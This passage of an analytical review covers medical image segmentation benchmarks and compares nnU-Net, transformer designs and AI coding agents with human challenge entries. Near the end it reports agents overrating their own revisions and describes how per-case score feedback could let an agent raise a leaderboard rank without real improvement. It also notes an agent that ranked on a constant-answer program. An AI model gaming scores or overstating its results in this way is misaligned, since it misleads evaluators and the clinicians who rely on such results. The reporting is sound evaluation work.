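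| U-Mamba (one version) | 0.913 | 0.862 | 24 |
| The same network without Mamba | 0.913 | 0.860 | 24 |
| SwinUNETR, a transformer, run in nnU-Net | 0.907 | 0.813 | 15 |
| SwinUNETR run in Auto3DSeg | 0.899 | 0.528 | 9 |

U-Mamba did no better than the same network with the Mamba layers switched off. Isensee and colleagues attribute its originally reported gain over nnU-Net to another feature of the network. This kind of experiment, called an ablation, removes one component and keeps everything else the same. It can show whether that component caused a gain, which a leaderboard does not show.

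The two SwinUNETR rows show how much the surrounding software can matter. nnU-Net and Auto3DSeg both prepare the scans and choose the training settings, and on kidneys the same design scored 0.285 higher in nnU-Net than in Auto3DSeg. The comparison isn't exact, because the Auto3DSeg version started from pretrained weights. Yet Auto3DSeg had won the KiTS 2023 challenge. Its developers evidently got much better results from it than a user running the default settings would, so the win was poor evidence about the software itself.

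BraTS is a poor benchmark for comparing designs. The 16 configurations run in nnU-Net scored between 0.902 and 0.915 on its brain tumours, but between 0.759 and 0.887 on kidneys. Nearly any competent design does about equally well on BraTS, so ensembles, post-processing and luck have more influence on the ranking.

Isensee and colleagues had a stake in the outcome because their group develops nnU-Net, and they tested most of the rival designs inside it. They point out that a convolutional network was also the best of the three networks they ran in Auto3DSeg. They limit their conclusion to networks trained from scratch on fairly small data sets, and expect that transformers may do better with more data.

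Later results are mixed. *Primus* (2025) introduced a transformer built for nnU-Net's framework, and reports that its second version is on par with the best convolutional networks. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) compared a version of Primus with ResEncL, a convolutional network, after pretraining both on the same brain scans. ResEncL ranked higher in 57 of 70 comparisons across five pretraining methods and 14 tasks. In *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026), nnU-Net detected 80% of small lesions, compared with 72% to 78% for four other designs. Individual tuning, which the study didn't do for those four, might have improved their results somewhat.

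The case for convolutional networks has therefore held up fairly well, though it may not last. Either way, the advice to compare any new design with a properly configured baseline still applies.

### First and second place in BraTS 2025

The winners of the 2025 glioma task published enough detail to test the obvious explanation for their success. *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Jain, Willems and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained three versions of nnU-Net. The first was the standard program. For the second, they inserted artificial tumours into healthy parts of the training scans, using a generator that earlier BraTS winners had released. For the third, they made some of the artificial tumours smaller, sometimes added two at once, and included more of the rarer tissue types. They submitted an ensemble of all three.

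Before that, they had tested the versions on 430 cases that they had kept out of training. Averaging the lesion-wise Dice scores they report for six regions gives:

| Version | Average lesion-wise Dice |
|---|---|
| Standard nnU-Net | 0.837 |
| Artificial tumours | 0.835 |
| Customised artificial tumours | 0.832 |
| Standard and customised together | 0.838 |
| All three together (the winning entry) | 0.836 |

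The standard program did as well as the winning entry. The team's own test gives no sign that artificial tumours were the reason the entry won, although someone who read only the ranking and the paper's title would probably conclude that they were. The artificial tumours may still have helped on the hidden cases, since a gain of a few thousandths would be hard to see in 430 patients.

Qu and colleagues came second without artificial tumours or an ensemble. Their program sends each scan to one of two networks, depending on whether the patient has already had treatment. Its lesion-wise Dice on the hidden test set, averaged over four regions, was 0.831, against 0.842 for the winners. The lead may well be real if the organisers used all of the roughly 800 planned test cases, but it doesn't show what the winners did better. One possible explanation is the size of their ensemble. They had trained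 the first two versions five times each, on different parts of the data, so the final entry probably averaged eleven networks. Submitting the standard nnU-Net, with and without averaging, would have been a simple way to test this.

The runners-up tested their own design on held-out patients after the challenge. Their method for scans taken after treatment clearly helped. For scans taken before treatment, they had chosen a new training formula because it raised the enhancing-tumour score on the validation leaderboard from 0.801 to 0.817. On the held-out patients, the formula did no better than standard nnU-Net, and it scored slightly lower for the whole tumour (0.887 against 0.893). Other researchers have good reason to copy only the post-treatment method.

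### Open rules and fixed architectures

Organisers can make a win easier to interpret by giving teams less freedom. FOMO25 let teams use any network and any fine-tuning method. The Self-Supervised Learning for 3D Medical Imaging Challenge (SSL3D), held at the same conference, had the narrower aim of identifying the best ways for a network to learn from unlabelled scans, according to its website, which is hosted by the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ, 2025).

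SSL3D provided 114,570 scans from 34,191 people. According to Munk and colleagues, teams had to use one of two networks, a convolutional network or a transformer, each with about 100 million parameters. The organisers then fine-tuned every entry in the same way. If two teams used the same network, a difference between their scores must have come from pretraining or chance.

Even then, "pretraining" covers several choices, such as what the network has to predict, how long it trains and how the team alters the images. The result also applies only to those two networks and that fine-tuning recipe. A pretraining method that works best with gentler fine-tuning could lose for that reason alone. The choice of network matters too. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* found that the pretraining method made the most visible difference when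 the transformer was outlining structures.

Under FOMO25's open rules, a team could find a combination of network, pretraining and fine-tuning that SSL3D would have excluded, but the result wouldn't show which part of the combination worked. Open rules therefore suit an organiser who is looking for the best program rather than comparing ideas, which is better done under fixed rules. *An OpenMind for 3D Medical Vision Self-Supervised Learning* (Wald et al., 2025) took SSL3D's controlled approach outside a competition, on the same scans, and found that pretraining can make a network outperform a strong nnU-Net trained from scratch.

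### ReX-MLE: AI agents as contestants

Researchers have begun to use old challenges as tests for AI agents. In December 2025, Kenia and colleagues published ReX-MLE, a set of 20 tasks from ten competitions. An agent receives the task description, training cases with answers, test images without answers and a scoring script. It then has 24 hours and a powerful GPU to produce its predictions, with no human help. Kenia and colleagues tested three systems, AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, which guide a language model, in this case GPT-5, through repeated rounds of writing, running and correcting code.

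They compared each agent with up to ten of the best human entries. For every metric, they found where the agent would have ranked, then averaged the ranks and converted the result:

percentile = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (number of human competitors)

With ten human competitors, an agent with a mean rank of 6 gets 1 − 5/10, or 50%. An agent that does worse than all ten has a rank of 11 and gets 0%, even if it would have come eleventh out of a hundred in the original contest.

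R&D-Agent had the best mean percentile, 12%, followed by AIDE with 9% and ML-Master with 5%. On ISLES'22, the 2022 stroke challenge, their Dice scores were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.00 respectively, compared with 0.79 for the human reference. The agents typically used only 10% to 20% of the GPU's memory.

The percentile can be misleading for a single task. In a longer, three-day run on ISLES'22, R&D-Agent had a percentile of 25% with a Dice score of 0.04, while ML-Master had 0% with a Dice score of 0.36. R&D-Agent's outlines would have been useless, but it presumably ranked better on one of the other metrics.

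Kenia and colleagues conclude that the choice of language model matters less than the agents' lack of engineering skill in medical imaging, but their ISLES'22 results fit poorly with that conclusion. ML-Master's Dice score rose from 0.00 to 0.65 when they replaced GPT-5 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They apparently ran each combination only once, so luck may have played a part, but ML-Master isn't fundamentally unable to handle brain scans if it can reach 0.65 with another model.

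Kenia and colleagues also ran the three agents on 11 medical competitions from MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle contests that OpenAI researchers turned into a test for agents. On the easiest, detecting cancer in small images of tissue, ML-Master scored an AUROC of 0.990, above the human reference of 0.983. For the other ten, they gave the agents the winning team's report and ran them again. Across the 30 comparisons, the agents did better with the report in nine, worse in 16 and the same in five. One of the ten was the near-chance MGMT task, where no report could have helped much. The agents of the time evidently couldn't turn a description of a good solution into a working one.

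To look for reasons the agents failed, Kenia and colleagues had GPT-5 check their logs for 13 of the winners' strategies from the survey by Eisenmann and colleagues. R&D-Agent followed far more of them than the other two agents, but none of the three used ensembles much. These findings can't establish why the agents failed, because the survey didn't show that the strategies cause wins.

### AMID, seven months later

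In July 2026, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development*, reported much better results on the same 20 tasks. Their system, AMID, runs several agents that try different approaches, while a separate reviewer checks how they divided the data, calculated the scores and formatted the output. It can draw on a library that includes nnU-Net and on a catalogue of pretrained medical networks. It also had 24 hours per task, on a GPU with less memory, and used GPT-5.5. The table compares it with the best of the three earlier agents on each task:

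| Task | Best earlier agent, GPT-5 | AMID | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke damage on MRI (ISLES'22), Dice | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Cells in microscope images, F1 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Abnormal teeth on X-rays, average precision | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Ten types of cell nucleus, F1 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Quality of CT images, score | 2.66 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Brain arteries on MRI, Dice | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
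| Which brain arteries are present on CT, accuracy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Improving ultrasound images, correlation | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

AMID equalled or exceeded the human reference on four tasks (cells, teeth, nuclei and CT quality). On the second-to-last task in the table, it had to identify which small connecting arteries each patient has at the base of the brain. Its final program gave the same answer for every patient and had an accuracy of 0.33. AIDE had the same accuracy in ReX-MLE, which placed it in the 33rd percentile, so an agent can apparently rank that high on this task without learning anything from the scans.

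Liu and colleagues ran the older systems with GPT-5.5 on three tasks to see how much of the improvement was due to AMID and how much to a better language model. On the X-rays of teeth, none of the older systems scored above 0.08, so AMID's 0.49 must come largely from its organisation or its tools. On outlining tissue in skin-cancer slides, however, R&D-Agent rose from 0.00 to 0.52 with the new model, close to AMID's 0.56, so most of AMID's apparent advantage on that task came from the model. With Claude Opus 4.8, AMID did worse on teeth (0.25) and better on tissue (0.64).

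### Which way the human comparison is biased

It is tempting to read the ISLES'22 row as meaning that agents are 0.08 behind people. But the original organisers keep their test sets closed. Kenia and colleagues therefore divided the public training cases into a new training set and a new test set, and scored the agents on the latter, while the human scores come from the original tests. Liu and colleagues say that the comparison is only approximate for this reason. The differences between the two settings don't all point the same way:

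| Difference | Whom it favours |
|---|---|
| Agents train on only part of the public cases | People |
| Agents have 24 hours and one GPU, while the typical team in 2021 spent 80 working hours and 267 GPU hours | People |
| The human reference is a top score, chosen from many entries | People |
| The new test cases come from the same pool as the training cases, while a hidden test set may include other hospitals | Agents |
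| Agents receive the test images, which teams that submit containers never see | Agents |
| The language model may have read published solutions and code | Agents |
| Pretrained networks may have learned from the test cases | Agents |
| Agents can use tools that didn't exist at the time of the challenge | Agents |
| The new test cases may happen to be easier or harder | Either |

Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so counting the rows doesn't show who is ahead. Some probably matter a lot on certain tasks. For example, AMID fine-tuned Cellpose-SAM, a 2025 cell-segmentation network, for the microscope images. If Cellpose-SAM's developers had trained it on the challenge's public images, it may already have learned some of the test cases.

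The benefit of having read published solutions probably grows as agents improve. In ReX-MLE, Kenia and colleagues gave agents the winners' reports, and the agents gained nothing overall, so a vague memory of the same reports is unlikely to have helped. A more capable agent could use that knowledge. This would bias a test of whether an agent can solve a new problem, but it is less of a concern for a hospital that wants a good program for a familiar one.

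### Fairer tests, and the models of autumn 2026

One remedy is to enter agents in challenges whose test sets are still hidden. Moris and Orlando did this with Claude Sonnet 4 in *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (2026). Their agent came sixth of 15 on both tracks of PUMA, the skin-cancer slide challenge. On PUMA's tissue task it scored 0.691, against 0.783 for the winner. On MILK10k, a skin-lesion classification challenge, it came 31st of the 125 methods that used no external data.

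These placings come from the official test servers, so the agent's scores can be compared directly with the human ones. It is harder to tell how much credit the agent deserves, because a researcher reviewed each stage and launched the experiments. The agent also worked within a prepared software framework, though nobody had to correct its modelling code. Its own scores somewhat overestimated its performance on the hidden tests. In detecting cell nuclei, it scored 0.717 in validation and 0.624 on the test.

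The other remedy is to run a strong human-made program on the same cases as the agents. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in November in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents had to write segmentation programs for 13 tasks using an ordinary processor. In the main experiment, they had up to eight hours and no pretrained networks or segmentation software. The paper compared their results with those of nnU-Net, trained on a GPU.

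On nine tasks with two-dimensional images, the agents' best programs had an average Dice of 0.602, against 0.605 for nnU-Net. This slightly flatters the agents, because it takes the best result on each task after the test. Their median result was 0.574. The three brain tasks, which use three-dimensional MRI scans, went less well:

| Task (Dice) | nnU-Net on a GPU | Agents' best neural network | Agents' best program without neural networks |
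|---|---|---|---|
| Gliomas before surgery | 0.860 | 0.684 | 0.744 |
| Gliomas after surgery | 0.623 | 0.502 | 0.546 |
| Older brain-tumour collection | 0.786 | 0.733 | 0.730 |

Computing power is a likely reason. On three-dimensional tasks, nnU-Net typically trained for 27 hours on a GPU, while the agents had no GPU. AMID scored 0.71 on stroke scans with a GPU and an older language model, which suggests that agents can do considerably better on brain MRI than they did in this table. Current models with a GPU may already match nnU-Net there, but this experiment didn't test that.

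*A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Machine Learning with Evidence-based Planning* (October 2026) reports an agent system that beats nnU-Net on brain tumours, with a lead of 0.022 in Dice on BraTS 2023 and an average lead of 0.019 over eight benchmarks. The BraTS lead would be remarkable, since the 16 nnU-Net configurations that Isensee and colleagues ran on BraTS 2021 differed by only 0.013 from best to worst. The data aren't the same, but a gap this large makes it worth checking first how well the system's developers had configured nnU-Net.

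Cao and colleagues also looked for signs that the language models had memorised the data. Eight of their 13 tasks came from data sets that appeared after the models' training ended. On the two-dimensional tasks in this group, the agents' median result was 96% of nnU-Net's, compared with 92% on older data. The tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't rule out memorisation as firmly as they suggest, but it does make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the agents' success.

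In a further experiment, the agents revised their programs' outlines one case at a time. When they could only look at the images, they rated 91% of the cases they changed as improved, but only 50% had improved. When Cao and colleagues told them the true Dice score after each attempt, the average score rose from 0.659 to 0.790, above nnU-Net's 0.765 on the same cases. If a challenge accepts predictions and reports a score for every case, an agent could raise its ranking in the same way without making its program any better on new patients.
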